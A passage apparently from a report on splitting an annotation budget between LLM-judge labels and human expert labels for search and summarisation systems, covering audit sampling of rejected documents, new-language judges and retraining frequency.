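| Choosing the judge and prompt | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
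| Audits | $4,000 | $10,000 | $7,000 | $5,500 |
| Model labels | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Disputed cases | $35,000 | $33,000 | $35,000 | $33,500 |

In medical or legal search, $45,000 buys only 4,500 expert labels, and missing a relevant document can matter far more than including an irrelevant one. The audit should therefore concentrate on documents the judge rejected. If the judge rejected 450,000 documents and experts find six relevant ones among 600 they check, the best estimate is that it missed 4,500 relevant documents, but the true number could be anywhere from under 2,000 to almost 10,000. If that range is too wide, experts should spend more of their time on the rejected documents most likely to be relevant.

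Fernandes and colleagues consider model labels inadequate for comparing specialised search systems by how many of the relevant documents each finds in its top ten results. A legal search developer comparing systems this way should set aside some queries for experts to judge thoroughly.

For a new language, the main uncertainty is the judge, so more of the budget goes to choosing and auditing it. The developer should also train a small retriever on the first labels and test it, since the Brazilian results showed that the judge with the best labels may not be the most useful. Human labels can also improve the judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a system that finds similar human-labelled pairs and adds them to the judge's prompt as examples. A few thousand human labels in the new language could then influence all half a million model judgments.

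Frequent retraining matters most for a model that writes summaries, because it needs fresh preferences in each round, whereas a retriever's relevance labels stay valid. With five rounds, each gets 200,000 model labels, 6,700 human labels for disputed cases and an audit of 1,100 labels. An audit of that size would detect a five-point fall in the judge's agreement with people most of the time. If the developer retrained every week for a year, each round would have only $962, less than the price of that audit. It would be better to collect human labels a few times a year and use model labels in between. Xu and colleagues' results support collecting human labels in large batches. Spreading the labels over several rounds beat collecting them all at once, but dividing them more finely brought no clear further gain.
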